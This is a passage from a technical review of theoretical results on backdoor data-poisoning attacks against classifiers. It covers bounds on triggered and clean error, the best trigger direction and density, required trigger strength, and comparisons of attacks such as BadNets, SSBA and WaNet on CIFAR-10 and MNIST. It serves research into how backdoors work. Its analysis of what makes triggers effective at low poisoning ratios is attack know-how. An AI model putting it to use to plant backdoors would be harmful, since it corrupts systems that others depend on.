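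The attack success rate would not show this failure, because it usually leaves out inputs that already have the target label, and those are the inputs on which the attack fails. The trigger moves inputs from class 1 to m₁ + η, where there is hardly any clean data, and the model learns the attacker's label for them. So part of the condition serves to keep triggered inputs from the target class in that class, which is not usually a goal of attackers.

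A trigger that points from class 1 towards the target class has a negative cosine and meets the condition at any strength. The lemma behind the theorem, as printed, does not cover this case, because it applies its inequality to both sides of the slab and the inequality fails on one of them. The theorem still holds, because its proof only needs the other side, where the signed condition is enough.

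### How loose the bounds are

Suppose the loss is absolute loss, the poisoning ratio is 5%, the classes are equally common, and the trigger is perpendicular to the line between the class means. Suppose also that the component of the clean data along the trigger is Gaussian with variance 1 and independent of the label and of everything else. The overlap term in the upper bound on the triggered error is then 20 times the probability that the absolute value of a standard normal variable exceeds a quarter of the trigger's strength.

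At strength 4, that probability is 0.317 and the term is about 6.3, so the bound is vacuous because absolute loss on probabilities cannot exceed 1. At strength 12, the probability is 0.0027 and the term is about 0.054, which guarantees an attack success rate of at least 78% if the learning error is negligible.

In this example we can also work out the overlap error (1−ρ)V itself, by numerical integration, and compare.

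| Trigger strength | Overlap term in Theorem 1 | Overlap term one line earlier in the proof | Actual overlap error on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3 | 0.75 | 0.062 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.046 | 0.0001 |
| 12 | 0.054 | 0.0027 | a few billionths |

The third column comes from the proof. Just before the final step, Wang and colleagues' bound has one part for clean inputs outside the slab and another for triggered inputs inside it, with the second part multiplied by a small weight, ρ/(1−ρ). They drop that weight and merge the parts to simplify the formula. This loosens the bound by a factor of about 20 at strengths of 8 and 12, and makes it uninformative at strength 4.

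The rest of the gap comes from where the proof measures the tails. The real overlap depends on the tails halfway between the clean and triggered clouds, so it shrinks roughly like exp(−s²/8) for strength s. The upper bound uses the tails only a quarter of the way along and shrinks like exp(−s²/32). The lower bound uses the full distance and shrinks like exp(−s²/2) if we ignore the radius of the ball.

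A vacuous bound from Theorem 1 doesn't mean the attack fails. The bound is vacuous at strength 4, but if the classes are well separated, the best possible classifier on the poisoned distribution still gives the attacker's label to about 90% of triggered inputs from class 1 and misclassifies only about 0.3% of clean inputs from that class.

What can bounds this loose establish? They do show which quantities matter, because the risk cannot be large unless the learning error or the tail probability is. They show that a learner with little error on the poisoned data cannot escape the floor in Theorem 2 if enough clean inputs lie at m₁ − η. And they settle questions about growth. The overlap falls exponentially in the square of the strength, while the risk of an ordinary learner usually falls only as a power of the sample size. A strength that grows very slowly with the sample size is therefore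 enough, and better constants would change the required strength by a fixed factor. (The case where clean data do not vary along the trigger at all is even simpler, since the tail probability is then exactly zero.)

The bounds are much less useful for ranking triggers, because a trigger with a smaller upper bound may still do worse than another. Wang and colleagues argue that the upper and lower bounds move together when the trigger's direction changes, which suggests the bounds could help with ranking, but the table shows how far a bound can be from the actual error. They seem to have noticed a similar problem with the poisoning ratio. They wrote in their 2023 preprint that a small ratio "will" lead to poor performance on triggered data, but changed this to "can" in the final version, which is the most an upper bound supports.

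### The constant in the definition of success

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, object to the definition of a successful attack. The definition requires only that the ratio of the triggered risk to the clean model's risk stay below some constant as the training set grows. The constant can be enormous, so an attack may meet the definition with no meaningful limit on its errors on triggered data.

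The objection holds for any particular training set. Suppose a clean model trained on n examples has a risk of 1/√n, which is 0.01 at n = 10,000. If the constant is 50, the definition allows a triggered risk of 0.5, and at that risk the attack may not work at all.

The objection no longer applies in the limit if the clean model's risk goes to zero. Fifty times that risk then also goes to zero, so the triggered risk must go to zero and the attack success rate must go to 100%. How soon this happens depends on how fast the clean risk falls. In the example, the triggered risk is guaranteed to be below 0.01 once n reaches 25 million.

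Many learners need far more data. Wang and colleagues cite a typical rate of n^(−2/(p+2)) for nearest-neighbour and kernel methods under squared loss, where p is the number of input dimensions. With p = 100, which is small for images, reducing the risk by a factor of 50 would take more than 10⁸⁶ times as much data, so an asymptotic guarantee at that rate gives no assurance in practice. Deep networks presumably learn faster because image data have structure that these rates ignore, but the theory does not cover that.

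I think the objection weakens the definition more than the theorems. Theorem 1 applies to finite samples, and its constants are explicit for absolute loss. At a poisoning ratio of 5%, the triggered risk is then at most 20 times r_pois plus the overlap term. To conclude that an attack is "successful", Wang and colleagues also assume that r_pois and the clean model's risk are of the same order, which introduces an unspecified constant. This assumption means that learning the poisoned data is about as hard as learning the clean data. They argue that it should nearly always hold, since the poisoned distribution usually belongs to the same broad class as the clean one. That is plausible for a fixed trigger and a fixed ratio, but it does not determine the size of the constant.

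Peinemann and colleagues also object to the factor 1/ρ, and this objection is harder to answer. If the attacker adds a single example to a training set of n, then ρ = 1/n and the bound on the triggered risk contains n·r_pois. With a clean risk of 1/√n, this term is √n, which grows without limit. The bound therefore cannot guarantee that an attack with one poisoned example succeeds, though Peinemann and colleagues prove by other means that such attacks can.

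They still use the clean half of Theorem 1. For one poisoned example at a single point, the overlap error on clean inputs vanishes and the bound reduces to r_pois/(1 − 1/n), which is about 1.001 r_pois with a thousand examples. Any damage to clean predictions is then included in r_pois. They judge the attack by a different criterion, that a triggered input gets the attacker's label with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a failure probability fixed in advance.

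*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) also avoids unspecified constants, by fixing a target attack success rate, such as 90%, and finding the smallest trigger strength that reaches it at each poisoning ratio. The resulting "budget curve" describes the trade-off an attacker faces between trigger strength and poisoning ratio. Computing this curve requires a specific model of the data and the learner. Wang and colleagues' order-of-magnitude definition is less precise, but it allows results that do not depend on the learner.

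### Correct labels and more than two classes

Theorems 1 and 2 cover two classes and an attacker who relabels the poisoned examples. In a short appendix, Wang and colleagues outline an extension. They argue that the method mainly relies on the difference between f_pois and f_clean, and that f_pois can be written down for other attacks too, so the rest should follow similarly.

The same approach also works well for more than two classes with one target label. The label probability function now has one value per class. At each point, poisoning multiplies the probability of every non-target class by 1 − w(x) and adds the removed probability to the target class. The absolute change at a clean input, summed over classes, is 2w(x) times the probability that its label is not the target. This reduces to the two-class problem, with "any other class" in place of label 1. However, there are more conditions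 on the trigger's direction, because a trigger should not move inputs of any class onto any class other than the target.

Clean-label attacks are harder to fit in. With the trigger only on inputs that already have label 0, the poisoned function becomes

f_pois(x) = λν₁(x) / [λν₁(x) + (1−λ−ρ)ν₀(x) + ρν₀(x−η)].

The poisoned training examples lie around m₀ + η, but the triggered inputs that the attacker wants the model to misclassify come from class 1 and lie around m₁ + η. If the two classes are far apart, there is almost no training data near these triggered inputs. The bound r_pois/ρ on the learning error relies on triggered test inputs following the same distribution as the poisoned examples, as they do in the original setting. They don't here, so an extension needs a new argument for this step.

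The effect can be seen in an example with two equally common Gaussian classes that have variance 1 in every direction and means 6 apart, a poisoning ratio of 5%, and a trigger perpendicular to the line between the means. With relabelling, f_pois at the point m₁ + η falls below one half once the trigger's strength exceeds about 2.4. In the clean-label attack, the required strength is about 6.4, a little more than the distance between the classes. If the attacker distorts the doctored inputs so that their mean is only 2 from the mean of class 1 before adding the trigger, the required strength drops to about 2.9. This fits Turner and colleagues' finding that clean-label attacks hardly worked until they made the doctored images difficult to recognise by their content.

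*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) bounds the error on triggered inputs for this case in terms of the victim network's loss on the poisoned training set, under conditions that address the same difficulty. One condition is that some network of the same kind gives the target class a very low score on triggered images of that class, so that the trigger weakens the evidence for the correct label. Another is that the triggers added to other classes at test time resemble those added to the target class in training, which is automatically true of a constant trigger. A third involves the difference between the victim's and the other network's scores for the target class.

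The bound depends on the training loss, so the victim must fit the poisoned examples with high confidence, not just classify them correctly. Peinemann and colleagues point out that this bound also scales roughly with the loss divided by ρ, so it becomes weak when the attacker controls only a few examples.

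## Where triggered data should lie: direction and density

For a trigger of a given length, direction matters in Theorem 1 only through the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class mean, measured along the trigger. Wang and colleagues ask which direction minimizes this tail probability. If both classes are Gaussian, it is the direction in which clean inputs vary least.

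### The direction of least variance

Their Theorem 3 assumes that the two classes have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ. According to the first part of the theorem, an attacker with a fixed trigger strength s should point the trigger along u_p, the eigenvector of Σ with the smallest eigenvalue, which is the direction in which the data within each class varies least.

To see why, write the trigger as η = s·u, where u has length 1. The component of a clean input along u, measured from its class mean, is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v = uᵀΣu. The tail probability is therefore

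h(s/4) = 2·P(Z ≥ s / (4√v)),

where Z is a standard normal variable. For a fixed s, this falls as v falls, and v is smallest at u = u_p. At strength 4, for example, a variance of 3 gives a tail probability of 0.56 and a variance of 0.5 gives 0.16.

The floor in Theorem 2 is also lowest when η points along u_p. It depends on the density of clean inputs around m₁ − η. For a Gaussian, the density at that point is proportional to exp(−½ηᵀΣ⁻¹η), so the floor drops as ηᵀΣ⁻¹η grows. Σ⁻¹ has the same eigenvectors as Σ but reciprocal eigenvalues, so ηᵀΣ⁻¹η is largest along u_p.

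The printed proof wrongly identifies u_p as the direction that minimises ηᵀΣ⁻¹η, the attacker's stated objective. In fact, u_p maximises it, and the minimiser is the direction of greatest variance, which is the worst choice for the attacker. For example, with variances of 3 and 0.5, a trigger of length 1 gives ηᵀΣ⁻¹η = 1/3 along the first direction and 2 along the second. The proof's conclusion still holds because the tail probability depends on ηᵀΣη, which u_p does minimise.

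The theorem says that u_p minimises the risks, but the proof only shows that it minimises the bounds. For Gaussian classes we can look at the overlap more directly. The clean inputs with label 1 form a cloud around m₁, and the triggered inputs form two clouds, around m₁ + η and m₀ + η. When clouds share a covariance, their overlap depends on the distance between their centres measured in standard deviations. The squares of the two relevant distances are

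ηᵀΣ⁻¹η and (m₁ − m₀ − η)ᵀΣ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀ − η).

The attacker needs both quantities to be large. Pointing the trigger along u_p makes one large, but the other also depends on where the class means are, so the sign of u_p matters, which Theorem 3 leaves out. If u_p has a component along the line between the means, one sign moves the target class towards the other class.

Wang and colleagues say that the Gaussian assumption is not essential and that the general rule is to follow the direction in which the clean density decays fastest. Outside the Gaussian case, that need not be the direction of least variance. Suppose clean inputs are uniform between −1.7 and 1.7 along one direction and Gaussian with variance 0.5 along another. The uniform direction has almost twice the variance, but its tail probability at strength 8 is zero because no clean input lies beyond 1.7. The Gaussian direction still has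 a tail probability of about 0.5% at that strength. Variance is a convenient proxy for tail probability, but it could mislead for pixel values, which have hard limits.

### The two-dimensional simulation

Wang and colleagues tested the rule with a kernel smoother on two Gaussian classes in the plane. The class means were (−3, 0) for label 1 and (3, 0) for the target label 0. Both classes had variance 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. The training set had 100 points, with a poisoning ratio of 20%, and they chose the bandwidth by cross-validation. They tried trigger strengths of 1, 3 and 5 and angles of 0, 45, 90, 135 and 180 degrees between the trigger and m₁ − m₀. They repeated every setting 20 times, with 1,000 test inputs per run.

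Longer triggers lowered the error on both clean and triggered inputs. The error on triggered inputs varied a lot with the angle and was smallest at 90 degrees. The error on clean inputs changed much less, though it was higher at small angles.

These results support the trend the theory predicts but hardly test the bounds. The upper bound covers nine settings, and its overlap term for triggered inputs is below 1 only at strength 5 and 90 degrees, where it is 0.39 under absolute loss. The simulation also counts classification errors, a loss the theorems exclude.

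A bigger problem is that the vertical axis is both the direction of least variance and perpendicular to the difference between the classes, so either property could explain why 90 degrees did best. Low variance means clean and triggered inputs overlap little. A perpendicular trigger does not push one class towards the other, and Li and Liu's analysis of a small convolutional network relies on this kind of orthogonality without using variance. Wang and colleagues note that the two directions coincide but do not treat it as a limitation.

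Swapping the two variances would distinguish between the explanations. The table gives the error on triggered inputs for the best possible classifier on the poisoned distribution, at strength 3 and a poisoning ratio of 20%.

| Trigger direction | Variance 3 between the classes, 0.5 across (as simulated) | Variance 0.5 between the classes, 3 across (swapped) |
|---|---|---|
| 0°, towards class 1 | 43% | 4% |
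| 90°, across | 2% | 24% |
| 180°, towards the target class | 19% | 2% |

After the swap, 90 degrees becomes the worst of the three angles for a learner with unlimited data, so being perpendicular is not what made it best before. The relation to the class means still matters, since 0 and 180 degrees have the same variance but different errors in both columns.

The swapped design also shows that the variance must be measured within a class. If we pool the data from all classes, the variance along the horizontal axis is 9.5, of which 9 comes from the distance between the class means. The vertical axis, with variance 3, would then look like the direction of least variance, but a trigger along it has an error of 24%.

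### Four attacks on photographs

To check the direction result on real attacks, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, WaNet and the newer Adaptive Patch and Adaptive Blend attacks. For each dimension of the data, they divided the absolute difference between clean and triggered data by that dimension's standard deviation, then plotted this relative change against the variance of the triggered data in the same dimension.

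WaNet, Adaptive Patch and Adaptive Blend produced larger relative changes in low-variance dimensions, and this pattern was weaker for BadNets. Wang and colleagues interpret the result as agreeing with the theory and confirming that the three attacks are effective compared with BadNets.

The relative change is a sensible measure because, if the dimensions are uncorrelated, its squares sum to ηᵀΣ⁻¹η, which the attacker wants to be large. But dividing by the standard deviation itself produces some of the pattern, because an attack that shifted every dimension equally would also show larger relative changes where the variance is low.

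The plot can also fail to show low-variance directions that mix several dimensions. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. If two pixels each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the direction that raises one and lowers the other equally has variance 0.01, although neither pixel looks unusual by itself.

The main limitation is that the comparison is correlational. The relative-change plot shows where four attacks put their changes, but the attacks also differ in their patterns, strength and training procedures, so the plot can't isolate the effect of direction. The order of the attacks in the plot also doesn't match their success elsewhere. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At a poisoning ratio of 1%, BadNets reached 100% attack success and 92.0% clean accuracy, while Adaptive Blend reached 92.7% attack success and 89.8% clean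 accuracy. Adaptive Blend is one of the attacks designed to keep triggered images close to clean ones inside the network, which may reduce its success.

### Changing only the variance

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* has a cleaner test. Its theory covers linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights, trained on two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, when the number of input dimensions is comparable to the number of training examples. The attacker adds a trigger to examples from one class and gives them the other label. The theory tracks the trigger alignment, meaning how far the learned weights point along the trigger. Under squared loss, and for a trigger that is nearly orthogonal to the class means, the alignment at strength s is approximately

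A·g·s / (B + C·g·s²), with g = uᵀ(γI + τΣ)⁻¹u.

Here u is the trigger's direction, γ is the penalty, τ is a positive number that does not depend on the trigger, and A, B and C are positive numbers that do not depend on the trigger's direction or strength. At any fixed strength, the alignment increases with g, which is largest when the trigger points along u_p. Its value there is 1/(γ + τσ_p), where σ_p is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ.

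This theory leads to the same direction as Wang and colleagues', but for a different reason. Their argument is about where clean and triggered inputs overlap. In this theory, any weight a linear classifier puts along the trigger also multiplies the variation of clean inputs in that direction, which adds noise to their scores. Squared loss penalises this noise, so the classifier puts more weight on the trigger when it lies in a direction where clean inputs vary little. A large penalty γ makes the direction matter less, because γ then outweighs τΣ in the formula for g.

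The accompanying simulation removes the confound by keeping the trigger perpendicular to the class means and changing only the variance along it, from 0.20 to 1.80. The inputs have 300 dimensions, the training set has 5,000 examples with a poisoning ratio of 20%, and the trigger strength is 4. The theory's exact formula gives an alignment of about 0.25 at the lowest variance and 0.18 at the highest. Regressions fitted to simulated data, with eight repetitions per setting, agreed with the theory and showed the same decline. Since orthogonality is constant here, it cannot explain the decline.

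This is strong evidence for linear regression, but besides alignment, attack success also depends on how strongly the weights point along the class means and how noisy the classifier's scores are.

The researchers also tested a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and automobiles. They computed the covariance of the pixels within each class, averaged the two, and picked 20 eigenvectors evenly spaced in log variance. They used each eigenvector in turn as the trigger, with strength 0.5 in both training and testing and a poisoning ratio of 5%. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so this trigger changes a pixel by about 2 of its 256 brightness levels on average. Over 25 runs per direction, attack success was highest for the low-variance directions.

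This comes close to a fair test of the adaptability hypothesis, because the pixel covariance is fixed before any training on poisoned data. It also holds the strength and the poisoning ratio constant, which the comparison of four attacks did not. The result still has two other possible explanations. Photographs vary mostly in broad, smooth patterns, so their low-variance eigenvectors tend to be fine textures, which a convolutional network may learn easily for reasons unrelated to variance. Some of the eigenvectors were also not perpendicular to the difference between airplanes and automobiles. That difference is probably a smooth pattern too, so the high-variance triggers may have interfered with the class features more than the low-variance ones.

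### From direction to density

A direction only describes a trigger that shifts every input in the same way. Many attacks change each image differently, and for those we need to know which region the triggered inputs should occupy. Wang, Li and Wong derive an answer for any trigger, constant or input-dependent.

They assume that the victim ends up with the Bayes-optimal predictor, the one that gives the true probability of each class under the poisoned distribution. Let d(x) be the density of clean inputs, d_trig(x) the density of triggered inputs, and r(x) = d(x)/d_trig(x) their ratio. The share w(x) of training inputs at x that are triggered then depends only on this ratio and ρ:

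w(x) = 1 / (1 + r(x)·(1−ρ)/ρ).

The rest follows the overlap argument from the two-class theory, which does not require the trigger to be a constant shift. Let q(x) be the probability of the target class on clean data. The damage to clean predictions is the average of (1 − q(x))·w(x) over clean inputs, and the attack's failure is the average of (1 − q(x))·(1 − w(x)) over triggered inputs. Both are small if clean inputs are rare where triggered inputs lie.

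For a fixed poisoning ratio ρ and a Bayes-optimal victim, any trigger that reduces one of these two quantities reduces the other in proportion, because they are again ρ and 1−ρ times the same integral. Wang, Li and Wong instead treat them as two goals that the attacker weighs against each other.

Because of the factor 1 − q(x), the attacker again loses nothing by placing triggered data where clean data already have the target label. This makes attack success harder to interpret, since a trigger that moves an image into a region a clean model already assigns to the target class succeeds even without poisoning. Testing the same triggers on an unpoisoned model would show how much of the success comes from a learned backdoor.

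"Low density" here means low relative to the density of triggered inputs. Where clean data never have the target label, the Bayes-optimal predictor gives that label once the triggered density d_trig(x) exceeds (1−ρ)/ρ times the clean density d(x), where ρ is the poisoning ratio. Triggered inputs must be more than 19 times as dense as clean ones at a poisoning ratio of 5%, and more than 99 times as dense at 1%.

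A constant shift can only achieve this by moving inputs away, since it leaves their spread unchanged. Other triggers can also concentrate them. Suppose clean pixels are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and a trigger sets a few of them close to their average value, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each such pixel makes triggered inputs about 10 times as dense as clean ones at the centre, so three pixels make them about 1,000 times as dense, even though no pixel has an unusual value. A BadNets patch on photographs works partly like this, because it replaces a corner that varies between images with one that does not. This may be why BadNets succeeds without large relative changes in low-variance dimensions.

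The experiments in *DSA* fit this account but do not isolate the effect of density. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10, with no defence, for the density-guided attack and three others. SSBA hides a different faint residue in each image, and BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels.

| Attack | Poisoning ratio 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density-guided | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |
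| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SSBA | 98.1% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| BppAttack | 98.3% | 12.8% | 5.1% |

The density-guided attack did much better at low poisoning ratios than the other two subtle attacks, SSBA and BppAttack. We would expect this if those two leave triggered images among clean ones. But the attacks also differ in other ways, and a plain visible patch did at least as well as the density-guided attack without any density guidance.

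The Bayes-optimal assumption is the weak point of the derivation. Wang, Li and Wong justify it by saying that large networks can approximate any function, but that does not mean training on a finite sample finds the right one. The assumption removes the learning error, which can be the larger part of the error on triggered inputs when there are few poisoned examples. In a sensitivity test, they shrank the clean classifier used to design the trigger from 1.2 million to 262,000 parameters and still saw attack success above 99%. This shows that the attacker can work with a rough estimate of q(x), but it provides little evidence about a victim that is far from Bayes-optimal.

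### The gap between classes

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) also favour sparse regions. In *The Eminence in Shadow*, they argue that relabelled points have the most effect in one such region, the thin band between two classes near the decision boundary. They define the band in a network's feature space, where a point belongs to it if its position along the line between the two class means is close to the midpoint, wherever it lies in other directions.

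They argue that few clean examples lie in the band, so a few relabelled points there can move the boundary without lowering clean accuracy much. Under their first proposition, if training changes the model's parameters only slightly, the share of the band that does not get the attacker's label shrinks at least as fast as a constant times e^(−k), where k is the number of poisoned points in the band. They report that five to ten such points raised the probability of relabelling the whole band above 95%.

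They support this with influence functions, which estimate how much one training example changes a model's parameters. The estimate multiplies the gradient of the example's loss by the inverse of the curvature of the training loss. Feng and colleagues report that a relabelled point in the band shifts the parameters about ten times as much as a point from the interior of a class whose feature vector has the same length.

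The gradient alone does not explain the advantage of placing triggered data near the decision boundary. In logistic regression, the push from an example is its feature vector times the gap between the predicted probability and the label. This gap is nearly 1 for a relabelled point deep inside the wrong class and one half for a point on the boundary, so the interior point pushes about twice as hard. But the model needs only a small change to switch its label for a point on the boundary, and few clean examples nearby resist that change. Turner and colleagues' clean-label result fits this explanation, since distorting images to make them hard to classify probably moves them towards the boundary.

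The curvature in the formula links the boundary account to the direction result. In logistic regression on fixed features, the loss has little curvature along directions in which clean features vary little. Dividing by a small curvature gives a large shift, so a poisoned point that stands out in a low-variance direction has a strong influence whether or not it lies near the boundary.

The two views therefore agree that triggered inputs should lie where there are few clean ones. The band restricts position only along the line between the class means, so an input can lie in the band and still be far from all clean data in some low-variance direction.

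The statistical and adaptability explanations differ on whether being near the boundary itself helps. The density derivation gives no reason to prefer the boundary, and clean data is often sparser elsewhere than between the classes. With class means 6 apart and variance 1 in every direction, the clean density at the midpoint is about 2% of its value at a class centre. At a point 6 away from a class mean in a perpendicular direction, it is about a hundred-millionth of that value. A learner with unlimited data would give the attacker's label more reliably at the second point. The case for the boundary therefore has to rest on learners with few poisoned examples, for which it matters most how little the model must change.

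The gap between the classes is not always sparse either. In Wang and colleagues' simulated data, about 11% of clean inputs lie within a distance of 1 from the midpoint between the class means, measured along the line joining them. Relabelling that band would substantially reduce clean accuracy. With the two variances swapped, only about 0.2% of clean inputs lie there.

Feng and colleagues' comparison cannot settle the disagreement, because points in the band and points in the interior differ in clean density as well as in distance from the boundary. A more informative test would compare a point in the band with one on the far side of a class, away from the boundary, where clean data are equally sparse. If both points had the same effect, density would be enough to explain it. With a linear classifier, poisoning would almost certainly work better in the band, because the classifier cannot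 relabel the far side of a class without relabelling the class itself. A flexible network could in principle relabel either region.

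## How strong the trigger must be

Pointing the trigger along the direction of least variance lowers the strength an attack needs. But for Gaussian data, by the second part of Theorem 3, the squared strength must still grow in proportion to ln n, where n is the number of training examples.

### A threshold that rises with the data

Wang and colleagues assume that a clean model's risk shrinks like n^(−γ) for some positive γ, and they hold the poisoning ratio fixed. The trigger has strength s and points along u_p, the direction in which clean data have their smallest variance, σ_p. They show that, for some constants c₁ < c₂, the attack succeeds if s² ≥ c₂ ln n and fails if s² ≤ c₁ ln n.

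The proof compares the overlap between clean and triggered inputs with n^(−γ), the standard the attack has to match. With variance σ_p along the trigger, the overlap term in Theorem 1 shrinks roughly like exp(−s²/(32σ_p)) and reaches n^(−γ) when s² is 32σ_pγ ln n. The lower bound in Theorem 2 shrinks like exp(−s²/(2σ_p)), so the attack fails while s² is below 2σ_pγ ln n, because the bound is still larger than n^(−γ).

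For n = 50,000 (the size of CIFAR-10's training set), σ_p = 1 and γ = 0.5, ln n is about 10.8, so the attack fails below a trigger strength of about 3.3 and succeeds above about 13.2. Between these values, the theorem does not determine the outcome.

These numbers only illustrate an asymptotic result, which ignores constant factors such as the 1/ρ in the bound for triggered inputs. Including this factor at a poisoning ratio of 5% raises the upper figure from 13.2 to 16.4.

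The lower figure, 3.3, has a different problem. Under squared loss, Theorem 2 squares the density and takes the square root of the learning error, but the proof of Theorem 3 does neither. Correcting this reduces the constant from 2σ_pγ to σ_pγ/2 and the figure to 1.6. The ln n rate does not change.

For Gaussian classes, we can close the gap by using the overlap itself instead of bounding it. If the trigger is perpendicular to the line between the class means, the overlap error shrinks roughly like exp(−s²/(8σ_p)), as in the comparison of the bounds with the actual error. The threshold for s² is then 8σ_pγ ln n, which gives a strength of about 6.6 in the example.

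The logarithm comes from the definition of success. At a fixed strength, the overlap error stays the same however much data the learner gets, while the clean model's error keeps falling. Eventually the overlap error exceeds the clean model's error, and the attack no longer counts as successful. An attack below the threshold can still work in practice. In the earlier example, the threshold is 6.6, but a trigger of strength 4 controlled the best possible classifier on about 90% of inputs from class 1.

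The standard also depends on how well the learner performs. With the rate n^(−2/(p+2)) that Wang and colleagues cite for nearest-neighbour and kernel methods, 100 input dimensions give γ ≈ 0.02, and the sufficient strength falls from 13.2 to 2.6. It falls because the clean model is so poor that a weaker trigger is enough to match it, not because the backdoor is easier to plant.

The required strength grows like the square root of ln n, so increasing n from 50,000 examples to 5 million raises it by only about 19%.

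### Triggers of any length

The required strength is also proportional to the standard deviation of clean data along the trigger, so reducing that deviation from 1 to 0.01 reduces the required strength from 13.2 to 0.13. Theorem 4 covers the limiting case, where clean data do not vary at all in some direction u (a degenerate distribution). Any trigger s·u with s > 0 then succeeds.

The proof uses the fact that every clean input matches its class mean along u, so the tail probability in Theorem 1 is zero and only the learning error remains. Wang and colleagues give the example of clean data lying on a horizontal line. A small vertical shift moves every triggered input off the line, where no clean data conflicts with the attacker's label.

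The two classes must also have the same value along u, an assumption the theorem does not state. If one class were at 0 along u and the other at 1, a trigger of length 1 could move one class onto the other.

Wang and colleagues argue that triggers people cannot see can work because high-dimensional data often have low-rank structure. Such data barely vary in some directions, so a tiny shift along one of them separates triggered inputs from clean ones. The trigger needs to be large only relative to the spread of the data in its direction.

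A faint patch in the dark corner of MNIST digits almost exactly meets the theorem's condition. The theorem does not cover SSBA, the attack that Wang and colleagues cite as their example, because SSBA has no constant trigger.

Low-dimensional data is not always degenerate in the theorem's sense either. Points on a circle form a one-dimensional set, but they vary in every direction of the plane. The theorem's conclusion may still hold, because a slightly shifted circle crosses the original at only two points and the overlap error is therefore zero. But clean and triggered inputs lie close together near those crossings, and a learner with limited data may confuse them.

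### Whether faint triggers are learned as fast

Theorem 4 also rests on Assumption 3, the earlier premise that learning the poisoned data is about as hard as learning the clean data. This premise concerns only the rate at which the risk shrinks, and the constants can differ greatly even when the rate is the same. In a degenerate direction, the poisoned label function has to go from f_clean(x) to 0 within the length of the trigger, so halving that length doubles the slope. Wang and colleagues do not discuss this, but the consequence is easy to calculate for the kernel smoother.

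Suppose all nearby clean inputs have label 1, their triggered copies have label 0 and lie a distance s away, and the poisoning ratio is 5%. If the smoother's bandwidth is 10s, then at a triggered query a clean point gets 99.5% as much weight as its triggered copy, so the smoother outputs about 0.95 for both clean and triggered queries. It still classifies clean inputs correctly, but the attack fails completely even though the overlap error is zero.

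The attack starts to work when 0.95·exp(−s²/(2h²)) falls below 0.05, which requires a bandwidth h of about 0.41s, or about 1/24 of 10s. To keep the same number of neighbours at this smaller bandwidth, a smoother needs about 24 times as much data if the clean data fill a line and about 590 times as much if they fill a plane. Since the bandwidth goes to zero as n grows, the smoother eventually resolves any fixed trigger. Theorem 4 is therefore consistent with this example, but the amount of data needed for the attack to work grows without limit as s shrinks.

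Learners that fit their labels closely do better, but they face a similar obstacle. Consider a linear model with a penalty λw² on the weight w along the unused direction. To change the prediction for triggered inputs from 1 to 0, it needs a weight of size 1/s. Minimising ρ(1 − ws)² + λw² shows that the model achieves a share

ρs² / (ρs² + λ)

of the required change. With λ = 0.001 and a poisoning ratio of 5%, that share is 98% at s = 1, 33% at s = 0.1 and 0.5% at s = 0.01. Without a penalty the share is 100% at any strength.

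In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) argue that, to first order, the average gradient of a network's loss over the trigger's pixels must equal the required change in loss divided by the product of the number of pixels and their intensity. Suppose a four-pixel trigger should lower the model's probability for the true label from 0.99 to 0.01, which raises the loss by about 4.6. The average gradient must then be about 1.1 if the trigger is at full intensity, and about 98 if its intensity is 3 out of 255 brightness levels.

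Weaker triggers also take longer to learn. In Li and Liu's two-layer convolutional network, the number of steps needed is proportional to 1/(ρ‖v‖³), where ρ is the poisoning ratio and ‖v‖ is the trigger's length, so a trigger half as long takes eight times as many steps. Weaker triggers must also be closer to orthogonal to the class features. If a trigger is as long as the features, the cosine of the angle between them must be well below ρ, which is 0.05 at a poisoning ratio of 5%. If it is half as long, the cosine must be well below about 0.006 at the same ratio.

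So Assumption 3 is reasonable for a fixed trigger as the amount of data grows without limit, but it fails for a fixed dataset as the trigger becomes fainter. This is a problem for Theorem 4, which is supposed to explain imperceptible triggers.

### Changing the brightness of a patch

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of trigger strength by running BadNets with patches of different brightness at a poisoning ratio of 5%. The patch set the lower right corner of the image, 2×2 pixels on MNIST and 3×3 on CIFAR-10, to a single value between 0 and 255. The table shows their results for a residual network. "Triggered" is the share of triggered inputs that the network gave the attacker's label.

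| Pixel value of the patch | 1 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean accuracy | 82% | 89% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| MNIST, triggered | 72% | 91% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | 82% | 81% | 87% | 90% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, triggered | 51% | 62% | 80% | 87% | 99% |

Brighter patches worked better, as Wang and colleagues expected. The clean accuracy is more informative, though they do not comment on it. On MNIST, it was 17 points lower with the faintest patch than with the brightest.

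The missing 17 points must be learning error, because at a poisoning ratio of 5%, overlap would barely change the best classifier's clean accuracy even if the trigger had no strength. This suggests that the network did badly at fitting contradictory labels on nearly identical images. Under Assumption 3, learning error should be about as small as a clean model's.

The MNIST runs also come closest to testing Theorem 4. Changing four pixels by one brightness level controlled the prediction for 72% of triggered inputs, so a very faint trigger in an unused direction can be effective. But with a training set of MNIST's size, it fell short of the complete success that the theorem predicts as the training set grows without bound. Results at one dataset size cannot refute an asymptotic claim, and the table gives no measure of variation between runs, so part of the shortfall may reflect the training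 set-up.

The CIFAR-10 runs are harder to interpret because the patch's pixel value does not measure the trigger's strength. The patch replaces pixels, so a patch of value 1 changes a corner pixel of value 120 by 119 levels, while a patch of value 30 changes it by only 90. In most photographs, the darker, supposedly weaker patch is therefore the larger change. The improvement with brightness must have another cause, perhaps that uniform dark grey corners are rarer in photographs than near-black ones.

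### Generative models

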